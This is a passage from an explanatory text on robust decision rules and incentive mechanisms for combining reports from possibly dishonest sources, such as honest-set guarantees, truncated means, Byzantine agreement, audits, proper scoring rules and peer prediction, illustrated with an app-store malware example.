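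Even gold questions that nobody can recognise wouldn't help against a worker who wants to lie about one app. The store can use that app as a gold question only if it already knows the answer, and then it doesn't need his label. He can answer every gold question correctly, earn the highest possible weight and use it on the app he was paid to lie about.

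## Decision rules that hold whatever dishonest sources say

A worker who answers every gold question correctly and lies about one app defeats any method that judges him by his answers. Wang and colleagues start from each source's honesty probability instead, and ask in which cases the decision will be right even if every dishonest source sends the most damaging report it can. The resulting guarantees hold against any attack strategy, as long as the honesty probabilities are correct.

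### Protected honest sets

The honest set is the set of sources that are honest in a given case. There are eight possible honest sets of the scanner, the analyst and the user, from all three to none, and the decision-maker doesn't know which is the actual one. For now, we assume that honest sources always report the truth.

A rule protects a set of sources if its decision is right whenever all the sources in the set are honest, whatever the others report. "Follow the scanner" protects the four sets that contain the scanner. Simple majority protects the four sets with at least two members. "Install unless all three report malware" protects only the set of all three, because a single dishonest source can get malware installed by calling it clean.

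A rule is ε-robust if the probability of a wrong decision is at most ε for every strategy that dishonest sources might use. The smallest such ε is the total probability of the unprotected honest sets. A protected set never leads to a wrong decision. An unprotected set gives the dishonest sources a way to force a wrong decision for at least one of the possible facts, and the decision-maker assumes that they always find it. The rule's worst-case accuracy is therefore the total probability of the protected sets, which she can calculate without listing any strategies.

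### Protected sets must overlap

No rule can protect every honest set. Suppose the scanner reports "malware" and the analyst and user both report "not malware". These reports could come from an honest scanner and two liars, or from a lying scanner and two honest sources. Any decision is wrong in one of the two cases, so no rule protects both {scanner} and {analyst, user}. The same argument applies to any two honest sets with no source in common.

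Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only obstacle. When every two sets in a collection of possible honest sets share at least one source, a decision rule can choose an option if all the members of some set in the collection name it. The rule can't choose two different options, because a source shared by two sets would have to name both. If the true honest set is in the collection, all its members name the correct option, so the rule chooses it whatever the dishonest sources report.

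An honest set and its complement (the set of all the other sources) never share a source, so a rule can protect at most one of the two. It can therefore protect at most half of the possible honest sets, which is four of eight with three sources and 512 of 1,024 with ten. The decision-maker's task is to choose a rule that protects the probable ones.

### The Most Probable Realisation rule

Wang and colleagues call an honest set a realisation and their rule Most Probable Realisation. For each option, the decision-maker considers the non-empty honest sets that could have produced the reports if that option were correct. She then chooses the option that has the most probable of these sets.

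Suppose the scanner, the analyst and the user are independently honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table pairs each possible set of honest sources with its complement.

| More probable set | Probability | Complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.336 | None | 0.024 |
| Scanner and analyst | 0.224 | User | 0.036 |
| Scanner and user | 0.144 | Analyst | 0.056 |
| Scanner | 0.096 | Analyst and user | 0.084 |
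| Total | 0.800 | | 0.200 |

If the scanner reports "malware" and the analyst and user both report "not malware", the most probable set behind "malware" is {scanner}, at 0.096. The most probable set behind "not malware" is {analyst, user}, at 0.084, so the rule follows the scanner. The rule protects all four sets on the left, which add up to 0.80. No rule can do better, because a rule can protect at most one set in each row, and this one always protects the more probable set.

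These numbers match those in the table for the weighted vote, and the two rules always make the same decision when the sources are independent and every honesty probability is above one half. The probability that exactly the sources in a given set are honest, divided by the probability that no source is honest, is the product of the odds p/(1 − p) of the sources in the set. The most probable set therefore has the largest sum of log-odds weights. When all the honesty probabilities are equal, both rules reduce to simple majority, which Muller and colleagues had already identified as a special case.

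But here 0.80 is the minimum probability of a right decision, whereas in the accuracy model it was the exact probability and held only while the sources kept their error rates. If dishonest scanners told the truth half the time, the decision would be right 90% of the time, and no strategy could bring it below 80%. The weighted vote is a good rule for sources like these, provided that the decision-maker enters honesty probabilities and leaves out any source below one half, because its negative weight would give attackers control.

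### When dishonesty comes in groups

The guarantee holds even if dishonest sources agree on what to say, because it covers every combination of their reports. Collusion is a problem, however, when it affects which sources are dishonest. If one party controls several accounts, learning that one is dishonest makes it more likely that the others are too, so the decision-maker cannot multiply their separate probabilities of dishonesty.

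Suppose a scanner has an honesty probability of 0.6. Three review accounts each have 0.55, but they belong to one person, so either all three are honest or none is. A weighted vote gives the scanner a weight of 0.405 and the accounts a combined weight of 0.602, so the accounts outvote the scanner when they all contradict it. Treating all four sources as independent gives a guaranteed accuracy of 61.2%, but the true figure is 55%, because the vote is certain to be right only when the accounts are honest. Most Probable Realisation uses the true probability of each possible set of honest sources. The probability that only the scanner is honest is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and the probability that only the accounts are honest is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the rule follows the scanner and guarantees 60% accuracy.

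The rule isn't always the best one, however. Wang and colleagues give a case in which it guarantees 0.5 while simply following one source guarantees 0.6. The following probabilities produce those figures:

| Honest set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Analyst and user | 0.4 |
| Scanner | 0.3 |
| User | 0.2 |
| Scanner and analyst | 0.1 |

When the scanner and the analyst agree against the user, the rule sides with them because the most probable explanation is that only the scanner is honest (0.3). But the rule can't protect that case. The analyst and the user can agree on a false report, and the rule then sides with them because it is more probable that both of them are honest (0.4) than that only the scanner is. Siding with the scanner and the analyst therefore protects only the case where both are honest (0.1), and it gives up the case where only the user is honest (0.2). Always following the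 user protects both cases where the user is honest, which have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The rule is still optimal if adding a source to an honest set never makes the set less probable. In general, finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Wang and colleagues prove this with the classic problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all directly linked to one another. They treat each link as a source and each point as the honest set made up of its links. Two honest sets then share a source exactly when a link joins their points, so a method that always found the best collection of overlapping sets would also always find the largest such group of points.

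In tests of several shortcuts on randomly generated cases with three to eleven sources, repeatedly swapping one honest set for a better one usually worked best. Most Probable Realisation generally did somewhat worse than the other shortcuts but better than simple majority. The differences shrank as honest sources became more common.

### Tossing a coin can help

When sources tend to be dishonest in groups, a partly random decision rule can also beat every deterministic one. Wang and colleagues show this with an example of eleven sources. All of them are honest with probability 0.12. Each of the eleven possible sets of ten is the honest set with probability 0.05, and each of the 330 possible sets of four is the honest set with probability 0.001.

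A rule without chance can protect the set of eleven and all the sets of ten. It can't protect all the sets of four, because many of them have no source in common. The most it can protect is the 120 that contain one particular source, so its guarantee is

0.12 + 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.79.

Now suppose the decision-maker picks at random from the options that at least four sources support. If ten or eleven sources are honest, only the correct option has that much support. If four are honest, the seven dishonest sources can give four votes to at most one rival option, so she is right at least half the time. The guarantee becomes

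0.12 + 0.55 + 0.33/2 = 0.835.

A fixed rule has to give up some groups of four completely, while the random rule gives each of them an even chance. The random rule works only if the attackers can't predict its choice. In some cases she would also knowingly toss a coin between two options, which may be hard to defend to the people affected.

### Honest sources that make mistakes

Honest sources sometimes make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues suggest counting these mistakes as malicious until someone works out a more precise treatment. A source that is honest with probability 0.9 and right 90% of the time when honest would then count as honest with probability 0.81.

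Treating every honest mistake as a vote for the attackers' choice is accurate when there are two options, because a mistaken source can only name the wrong option, just as a liar would. With more options it is too pessimistic, because many mistaken sources would name other wrong options, which does less harm.

Even with two options, doubts about honesty and competence compound quickly. If a source is honest with probability 0.7 and right 70% of the time when honest, the rule assigns it 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ignores it. Its report could be worthless, because the source would be right exactly half the time if malicious sources told the truth one time in thirty.

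Honest sources can also be wrong together, as when the scanner and the analyst rely on the same database, and the decision-maker again has to deal with sources that fail in groups. Wang and colleagues also assume that all honest sources have the same evidence, so every disagreement is a sign of malice. They accept that this assumption doesn't fit investment advice or product ratings, where honest people often disagree.

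### The price of assuming the worst

Suppose each of eleven reviewers is independently honest with probability 0.45. Most Probable Realisation ignores them all, so the decision-maker does no better than a coin toss. If the dishonest reviewers always lied, this would still be better than following a majority vote, which would be right only 36.7% of the time. But if the dishonest reviewers were lazy and answered at random, each reviewer would be right 72.5% of the time and the majority 94.7%.

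If these are the only two possibilities, a majority vote is better on average whenever the probability of laziness is above about 23%. A decision-maker with good reason to think most bad reviewers are lazy would do much worse on average by insisting on a guarantee. She would have less reason to risk a majority vote if one wrong decision could ruin her, or if attackers could find out that she had started to trust the majority.

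### Limiting the number of dishonest sources

An honesty probability can depend on the decision rule. Following the scanner guarantees 80% only if the scanner's honesty probability stays at 0.8 after attackers learn that no other source affects the decision. An attacker with enough money or skill to take over one source will choose the scanner, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

One answer is to assume only that the attackers control at most k of the n sources, and to let them choose which. The honest set then has at least n − k members, and any two sets of that size share a source if 2(n − k) > n, or equivalently n > 2k. With three sources and at most one corrupted, simple majority is therefore always right if honest sources don't make mistakes, whereas following the scanner can be wrong every time. The decision-maker now needs a reliable limit on k instead of an honesty probability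 for each source.

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) study this approach for truthful experts who can be wrong. Each expert reports 1 or 0, such as for "malware" or "not malware". The truthful experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way, and the decision-maker doesn't know how. The adversaries know the correct answer and everyone else's report, and they can collude. The decision-maker combines the reports into a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the distance between that number and the correct answer.

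The proposed solution, the truncated mean, discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, as some sports do with judges' scores. If five experts report 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and at most one is an adversary, the decision-maker drops one 1 and one 0. The remaining reports average 2/3, compared with 3/5 for all five.

When truthful experts are evenly divided, the truncated mean gives an adversary more influence than the plain average does. With truthful reports of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the adversary can move the truncated mean between 1/3 and 2/3 but the plain average only between 2/5 and 3/5. When the truthful experts agree, however, the adversary cannot change the truncated mean. If all four report 1, the truncated mean is 1, while the adversary can lower the plain average to 4/5.

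### How the loss grows with the share of adversaries

Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, though not in the sense used for multiplicative weights. Here, regret is the decision-maker's expected loss minus that of an ideal observer who sees only the truthful reports and knows exactly how the experts' errors are related. If q is the accuracy of a truthful expert and γ is the share of adversaries, the truncated mean has a worst-case regret of

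(1 − γ)(1 − q)/(1 − 2γ),

and no other rule has a smaller one, provided that γ isn't too large. The table gives the values for experts who are right 80% of the time about malware and clean apps alike, with even starting odds.

| Share of adversaries | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.267 |
| 30% | 0.350 |
| 37.5% | 0.500 |

When 37.5% of the experts are adversaries, the reports are no better than a guess, and above that share the best rule is to ignore them. The limit is below one half because truthful experts make mistakes that the adversaries can exploit.

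The case of four truthful experts and one adversary shows how. Suppose that when the app is malware, there is a 0.733 probability that all four truthful experts say so, and otherwise only one does. When the app is clean, there is the same probability that none of them says "malware", and otherwise three do. Each expert can then be right 80% of the time. An observer who saw only the truthful reports would always know the answer, since one or four reports of "malware" mean the app is malware, and none or three mean it is clean.

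The adversary spoils this by reporting "malware" when the app is clean and "not malware" when it is malware. Whether the app is malware or clean, the decision-maker now sees either one or four "malware" reports. Her best response is to classify the app as malware if she sees four and as clean if she sees one, which is wrong with probability 0.267. The truncated mean follows the same rule.

The regret depends on the share of adversaries, not on the total number of experts, so a panel of a hundred with twenty adversaries has the same guarantee as a panel of five with one. Condorcet's theorem, which implies that large groups are almost infallible, applies only when errors are independent, and Guo and Kong don't assume independence.

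The decision-maker may also misjudge k. Guo and Kong find that regret grows roughly in proportion to the size of this error. With twenty experts, two of them adversaries, the model's worst-case regret is 0.225 if she discards two reports at each end, 0.280 if she discards none, and about 0.257 if she discards four at each end. In this example, discarding two too many at each end therefore adds less regret than discarding two too few.

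If she has to choose one option instead of a number, the best rule is again to discard k reports for each option and follow one of the remaining reports at random. With k = 1 and reports of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, she chooses "malware" with probability 2/3.

Under squared loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the best answer after four reports of "malware" is 0.733 instead of 1 when there are four truthful experts and one adversary. To calculate this answer, she needs to know the starting odds and the experts' accuracy. Guo and Kong prove that if she knows neither, no strategy does better in the worst case than answering 1/2 every time, even when there are no adversaries.

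### A test with image classifiers

Guo and Kong tested their rules on programs that decide whether a photograph shows a particular kind of object, such as a cat. They trained 100 programs, each on 20,000 images drawn at random from a collection of 50,000. The programs averaged about 85% accuracy. Guo and Kong then added simulated adversaries. Some always contradicted the majority of the truthful programs, and others answered at random.

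Against adversaries who always contradicted the majority, the rule for squared loss did better than a majority vote or a plain average. The plain average became much worse as the number of adversaries grew. Against a few random adversaries, the plain average did best, because the rule for squared loss was too cautious.

When the task was to choose one answer, the random version of the truncated mean and a majority vote were each right about 96% of the time. A single program trained on all the images reached about 98%. The test therefore gives little reason to replace majority voting when the truthful sources are numerous and mostly right. The truncated mean's advantage was that it gave better probability estimates.

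### One adversary against any number of experts

The truncated mean relies on truthful experts being equally well informed. Guo and Kong also consider experts who report probabilities and may know everything or nothing. Suppose one expert knows that the app is malware and reports 1, eight know nothing and report 1/2, and one adversary reports 0. If the app were clean, the informed expert would report 0 and the adversary 1. The decision-maker would see the same ten numbers in both cases, so she can do no better than answer 1/2.

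Adding more uninformed experts wouldn't help if only one expert knows the answer. With two options, one adversary is enough to make the reports worthless, and with m options, m − 1 adversaries are enough. In this example, the truncated mean would discard the informed expert along with the adversary. The sets again don't overlap, because the informed expert and the adversary could swap roles without changing the reports.

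### Byzantine generals

Computer scientists met a stricter version of the problem when designing systems in which several computers must agree on an action. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described it as a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some generals may be traitors. The loyal ones must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, that plan must be the commander's. Engineers now call a component that can send arbitrary or contradictory messages a Byzantine fault.

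Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that this is possible only if there are more than three times as many generals as traitors. Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat. If the other lieutenant is lying, the first must attack. But he would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent the two lieutenants different orders, so he must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant obeys his own order and retreats. When the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore follow different plans.

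With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all compare the same three messages and reach the same result.

A crash fault is much easier to handle because a crashed computer stops sending messages but never sends a false one. One surviving source with the right answer is therefore enough. The table compares how many sources are needed to withstand k faulty ones, assuming that the others are always right and messages arrive on time.

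| Type of fault | Sources needed | For k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources fall silent | k + 1 | 11 |
| Sources lie to one decision-maker | 2k + 1 | 21 |
| Participants lie to one another and must agree | 3k + 1 | 31 |

The last requirement is higher because a traitor can tell different participants different things. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, a traitor can't misreport what someone else said, and 3k + 1 participants are no longer needed. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, even crash faults require more than 2k participants, since nobody can distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. An app store that collects all the reports itself faces only the middle case.

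### Guarantees against arbitrary crowd workers

Crowdsourcing offers something that a single decision doesn't, many answers from the same people. Kleindessner and Awasthi use this to estimate error rates when almost half the workers are adversaries. If two workers make independent mistakes at rates e and f, the probability that they agree is

1 − e − f + 2ef.

Suppose three workers have error rates of 30%, 20% and 10%. The first two agree on 62% of apps, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 74%. These agreement rates are enough to recover the error rates if the workers are right more often than wrong.

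Adversaries' mistakes may be correlated, which adds an unknown term to the formula. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that the equations still have at most one solution if at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers have fixed error rates below one half. They also give an example in which exactly half the workers are adversaries and two different solutions fit the equations. The guarantee also assumes that the adversaries can't react to the other workers' answers.

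Even this guarantee doesn't stop the malicious worker who labels 95 of 100 apps correctly and lies about five. The method would correctly estimate his error rate at 5%. It tests for adversaries by checking whether workers' mistakes are correlated, so only colluding liars would stand out, since a lone liar's mistakes aren't correlated with the random mistakes of honest workers.

Two papers propose ways for a decision-maker to cope with a dishonest majority. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in principle tolerate far more than half of the workers being adversaries, but it assumes that adversaries ignore the honest workers' answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) allows adversaries to collude and to know how the reliable workers behave, but it requires the decision-maker to rate a few items herself.

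In one model, workers rate a large collection of items, and a decision-maker wants to select the best ones. The reliable workers, who may be a minority, roughly agree with her and make independent errors, so they should form one large group with similar ratings. If at least 30% of the workers are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size, and she can find the right one by comparing each group's ratings with a few of her own. Each worker rates only a few items, so two workers may have none in common, and the method has to infer the groups from the overall pattern of ratings.

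The decision-maker needs her own ratings when fewer than half the workers are reliable. Without them, the adversaries could imitate a group of reliable workers but swap the items, praising bad ones as the reliable workers praise good ones. The decision-maker is a source that belongs to every honest set, so any two honest sets overlap.

The number of ratings she has to make doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but the workers have to make many more. Suppose 30% of the workers are reliable, and she wants the best 10% of items with an average loss in quality of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas of Steinhardt and colleagues require about 1,000 ratings from her and 3.7 million from each worker, though the researchers suspect that fewer from each worker would be enough. The guarantee covers average quality, so a few bad items can still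 be selected, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to promote only one.

### Where honesty probabilities come from

All these guarantees depend on something that the reports can't fully establish, such as an honesty probability or a limit on the number of adversaries. Wang and colleagues don't cover how to obtain the honesty probabilities and instead refer to existing methods for evaluating trust. Many of those methods use track records, which malicious sources can improve by camouflage.

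Suppose the decision-maker consults the scanner and the analyst, with honesty probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and a reviewer who has been right about twenty minor apps. Laplace's rule gives the reviewer a 21/22 probability of being right next time. If she uses this as his honesty probability, his weight is 3.04, more than the other two's combined 2.23, so she follows him and calculates a guarantee of 95%. But if every malicious reviewer would also have told the truth those twenty times, his record leaves his honesty probability at 0.6, and the true guarantee is only 60%. With the correct figure, she would have followed the scanner and had a guarantee of 80%.

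Random errors in the estimated honesty probabilities are much less harmful. Like the accuracy of a weighted vote, the total probability of the protected sets is a sum of products in which each source appears once. Bai and colleagues' argument about unbiased estimates therefore applies here too, and the guarantee is correct on average if the errors are independent and average zero. Camouflage keeps them from averaging zero because it raises the estimates for the sources that intend to exploit them.

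She could try to treat track records as cautiously as reports, by assuming that malicious sources would have behaved in whatever way now misleads her most. A correct report would then never raise the probability that a source is honest, since a malicious source might have made the same report. If honest sources never made mistakes, a single wrong report would lower that probability to zero. She would have to base her initial probabilities on other evidence, such as how she recruited the source, who pays it and how much it would cost to corrupt it.

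That would be too strict for many purposes. As Wang and colleagues point out, a malicious source that never gives false information is not a threat, so a good method must balance the value of a source's true reports against the danger that they are camouflage. They expect that honesty probabilities should rise after truthful reports. They suggest that reasoning about honest sets might lead to a formal way to update these probabilities, but leave this to future work.

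## Making truthful reporting the source's best choice

A source's honesty depends partly on what it gains by lying, and the decision-maker can often change that gain. If she makes truthful reporting the source's best choice under every decision rule she might use, its reports depend only on what it knows. Its accuracy is then fixed, and the log-odds formula applies again.

### Audits and fines

Suppose a developer offers a reviewer a payment G to call a harmful app clean. The app store investigates the app with probability a. If it finds a lie, it blocks the app, so the reviewer loses the developer's payment, and it fines him F. A lie then brings him (1 − a)G − aF on average, and the truth is his best report when

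a ≥ G/(G + F).

With G = 100 and F = 400, the store has to audit one app in five. If the developer pays for the report whatever happens to the app, the reviewer keeps G even when an audit exposes him, so the store has to audit one in four.

If the reviewer makes honest mistakes, the store must audit more often and compensate him for the fines. Suppose his evidence is right 90% of the time, and the store can see only that a report was wrong, not why. An audit then finds an error in 10% of honest reports and 90% of reports that contradict his evidence, a difference of 80 percentage points instead of 100. The required audit rate rises from 20% to 100/(100 + 0.8 × 400), or about 24%. An honest reviewer now pays an average of 9.5 in fines per report, so the store must pay him at least that much to keep him.

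The gain G depends on the decision rule, since a developer will pay more for a report that carries more weight. The store should therefore choose an audit rate high enough to offset the largest gain under any rule it is considering. If it sets the rate while a reviewer has little influence and later gives his reports more weight, telling the truth may no longer be his best choice.

Audit rates must also rise with the stakes. Auditing 5% of all apps, with a fine of 400 for lying, deters a reviewer only from lies that would gain him up to 21. If he is offered 100 to lie about one important app, he still expects to make 75, and he loses nothing by reporting honestly on twenty minor ones.

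The store also has to keep auditing when the audits find nothing. Suppose an audit costs 10 and an undetected lie costs the store 200. Ignoring fines, an audit is worth its cost only if at least one report in twenty is a lie. If the audits deter every lie, a store that decides each week whether to audit will stop, and lying will become profitable again. The one-in-five audit rate therefore deters lying only if the store can commit to it.

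### Scoring a stated probability

Sources can often report a probability instead of a plain "malware" or "not malware". A scoring rule then rewards or penalizes the source based on the stated probability and what turns out to be true. The rule is proper if a source expects to do best by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if it expects to do worse with any other report.

The best-known example, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalises the squared error. If the analyst states a probability p that the app is malware, the penalty is (1 − p)² when it is malware and p² when it is clean. The table compares the analyst's expected penalty under this rule with his expected penalty under a rule that penalises the absolute error, when he believes the probability is 0.7.

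| Stated probability | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An analyst who believes an event has probability 0.7 minimizes his expected squared error by reporting 0.7, but minimizes his expected absolute error by reporting 1. Absolute error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards him for claiming a certainty he doesn't have.

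A proper rule makes truthful reporting best for someone who cares only about the score. If the analyst believes b and states p, his expected squared error is b(1 − b) + (p − b)², so a small exaggeration barely raises it. Suppose the store charges him 500 times the squared error, and a competitor of the app's developer pays him 1 for each percentage point he adds. His best report is then b + 0.1. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the exaggeration to one percentage point but doesn't remove it.

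To correct for the exaggeration, the store has to know how much the competitor is paying. It can then subtract the 0.1 to recover the source's belief, except near 1, where he has no room to exaggerate. The adviser with a known bias in the cheap-talk example would have responded by exaggerating more, but here each further point of exaggeration would cost the source more in penalties than it brings in.

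### Experts who want influence

Many experts care less about a score than about the influence it brings. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls into election forecasts and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a poor rating could lose business.

In one model, experts state probabilities for a series of events, and after each event an algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Each expert wants to maximise their expected weight, so truthful reporting is their best choice exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule. This holds even if experts collude to maximise their combined weight, because each one adds most to the total by reporting truthfully.

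The usual algorithms make truthful reporting an expert's best choice if they penalise squared error, but not if they penalise absolute error. FiveThirtyEight mainly used absolute error when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 49% and another is certain it will happen. Under absolute error, the first expert minimises their expected penalty by reporting 0. The two beliefs average 74.5%, but the algorithm receives reports of 0 and 100%, which average 50%.

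This rounding can double the worst-case loss. If experts are honest, the standard deterministic algorithm's long-run loss is at most about twice the best expert's. Suppose instead that two selfish experts always report opposite certainties, and the algorithm always follows the wrong one. Each time, the wrong expert privately thought the odds were nearly even, so the absolute error of his belief was about one half. The better of the two experts is wrong at most half the time, so his beliefs lose about a quarter of a point per event, while the algorithm loses a full point, four times as much.

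Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduce the factor of four to about 3.41 with a different proper rule, and to 2.62 with an algorithm that also randomises. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no algorithm of this type can make the average regret vanish when losses are measured by absolute error, whether or not it makes experts truthful. This is possible if the experts are honest. A truthful algorithm's weights can't track the losses exactly, because a proper rule must favour an expert who always says 50% over one who is always certain and right half the time, although both have the same average absolute error.

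Their simulations were more encouraging. With ten experts who switched between being well and poorly informed, the truthful algorithms lost about 2% more than the best expert after 10,000 events. The standard algorithm, facing experts who rounded their beliefs, lost 15% to 20% more.

### Relative influence

An expert's influence depends on his share of the total weight, so he should care about that share. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that an expert who does can gain by misreporting under multiplicative weights, even when losses are measured by squared error.

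Suppose three experts start with equal weights, and the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by one minus half the squared error of their report. Two experts report 0, and the third believes the probability is one half. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the third expert keeps is a larger share of the total. He therefore maximizes his expected share by reporting about 0.533 instead of the one half he believes, though the gain is only about 0.02 percentage points.

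Freeman and colleagues remove it by comparing each expert's loss with the weighted average loss:

new share = old share × (1 − η(own loss − average loss)).

The shares add up to 1 without rescaling. An expert's new share falls linearly as his own loss rises, so he maximises his expected share by minimising his expected loss. Under a proper scoring rule, he does this by reporting his true belief. With K experts and T events, the regret is at most 2√(T ln K), the same order as for the usual algorithms.

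They tested the method on forecasts for the 267 games of an American football season, using the 302 people who had predicted every game. When both algorithms received the same forecasts, the truthful method did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, so it gave up little accuracy. The test doesn't show whether the method makes people more honest, because the forecasters were competing on FiveThirtyEight's public leaderboard and weren't responding to either algorithm.

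Sometimes the decision-maker sees only the forecast of the expert she picks, as when a television station invites one weather forecaster a day. The extra regret of Freeman and colleagues' method then grows with T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of days. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, reduce this growth to roughly √T, which is nearly the best possible even with honest experts. Over 10,000 days, ignoring the other factors, this lowers the extra regret from about 464 to 100.

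### Experts who plan ahead

These methods assume that experts think only about their influence on the next decision. Freeman and colleagues found examples in which an expert who looks further ahead can gain slightly by misreporting. They proposed another method that prevents this but couldn't prove that its regret vanishes.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem with a lottery. For each past event, their algorithm draws one expert at random and gives that expert a black mark with probability

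½ + ¼ × the expert's loss on that event.

The expert with the fewest marks makes the next forecast, and the algorithm then redraws all the marks. Lowering an expert's expected loss on an event makes him less likely to get a mark for it, which can only help him in later selections. Truthful reporting is therefore his best choice whether he wants to be selected next or later on.

The proof assumes that each expert treats the events as unrelated and doesn't expect rivals to change their forecasts because of earlier results. The method also learns slowly when there are many experts, because it draws only one expert per event. Its regret grows with √N for N experts, instead of √(ln N), so with 1,000 experts it is about twelve times as large, ignoring constants and terms that depend on the number of events. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any truthful method for such experts must have a similar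 disadvantage, but they haven't proved it.

All these experts want influence for its own sake. Giving more weight to sources that report truthfully does not make a source honest if it wants that weight in order to cause wrong decisions, as the bought account does.

### Paying for agreement

Audits and scoring rules work only if someone can learn the truth at least sometimes. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead pays a source according to how well its report predicts another source's report.

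Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and malware and clean apps are equally likely. If one finds malware, the probability that the other does too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The store therefore predicts a 68% chance that the second reviewer will report malware if the first does, and a 32% chance if the first reports "not malware". The store pays the first reviewer one minus the squared error of that prediction. If he finds malware and the other reviewer is honest, he expects 0.782 from reporting it and 0.653 from lying. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody verifies whether the app is malware.

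But the reviewers can earn more without looking at the app. If both always report "malware", each report is scored on a predicted 68% chance that the other reviewer also reports "malware". The other always does, so each earns 0.898. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the reports carry no information about the app.

The store can fix this when the reviewers label many apps. It pays each reviewer according to how much more often the reviewers agree than they would by chance, given how often each says "malware". Reviewers who report what they find agree on 68% of apps, compared with 50% by chance.

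| What both reviewers do | Payment for predicting the other's report | Payment for agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Report what they find | 0.782 | 0.18 |
| Always report "malware" | 0.898 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite | 0.782 | 0.18 |

As the last row shows, a single reviewer who reverses all his labels also gets 0.18, because the new payment counts any difference from chance, in either direction. The scheme gives him a reason to look at the apps, but still no reason to prefer honest labels to reversed ones. As with the Dawid-Skene model, the store needs outside information to tell the two apart.

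Both payments work only if the two reviewers' evidence is related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for doing economic theory with the help of language models, recounts a failed attempt to obtain honest grades through peer prediction. It points out that if a report is scored against something unrelated to the reporter's own evidence, giving the same answer every time does at least as well as reporting honestly.

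### Crowds that also contain adversaries

Adversaries can make these payments fail for everyone else, because a reviewer who expects his peers to lie may no longer do best by telling the truth. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) studies crowds in which some workers want money and others collude to cause harm.

If the store compares each worker with a random peer, a share α of adversaries can make lying pay up to about 4α more than telling the truth, even with unlimited tasks. With 4.5% adversaries, this margin is as large as the whole payment of 0.18, so the guarantee is useless.

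Schoenebeck and colleagues reduce the margin by comparing a worker with each of the others on a separate batch of tasks, so an adversary can corrupt only the batches that involve him. A learning algorithm designed for partly corrupted data then estimates how the worker's reports relate to those of a typical honest peer, and the store pays the worker based on that estimate. As the numbers of workers and tasks grow, truthful reporting becomes a best reply, up to an error that shrinks to zero. Truthful reporting also pays every self-interested worker strictly more than reporting without looking at the tasks.

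However, the guarantee requires the share of adversaries to be below 1/900 when every pair of workers is related in the same way. In a version based on the Dawid-Skene model with equally good workers, the limit is 1/2,700 or lower, depending on how informative the labels are. A crowd of 9,000 could therefore include at most nine adversaries in the first case and three in the second.

The aggregation rules in the previous section tolerate far larger shares, but they assume that the other sources are truthful. Guo and Kong suggest that suitable payments could make self-interested experts behave like the truthful ones in their model. On these figures, the payments would fail at a much smaller share than the truncated mean would. The limits come from the learning algorithm, so a better algorithm might raise them without any change to the payment scheme.

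*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) describes payments for a "hybrid" crowd of experts who can state probabilities and non-experts who know only, say, that rain is likely. People can choose either kind of report, and truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. Guo and Kong include this paper among their citations for crowds that include adversaries, but its model has none, so it doesn't show what share of adversaries the payments could tolerate.

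Schoenebeck and colleagues don't try to make adversaries honest, since adversaries rarely respond to payment, and they leave detecting and punishing them to future work. They also assume that a self-interested worker treats all tasks alike, so a worker who labels 95 apps correctly and lies about five chosen ones counts as an adversary. If he knows every answer and his peers are right 80% of the time, lying lowers his payment for agreement from 0.30 to 0.27. A developer can easily reimburse him for that loss of a tenth of his pay.

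### When someone else pays more

With an audit rate a and a fine F, lying pays only if the gain exceeds

aF/(1 − a).

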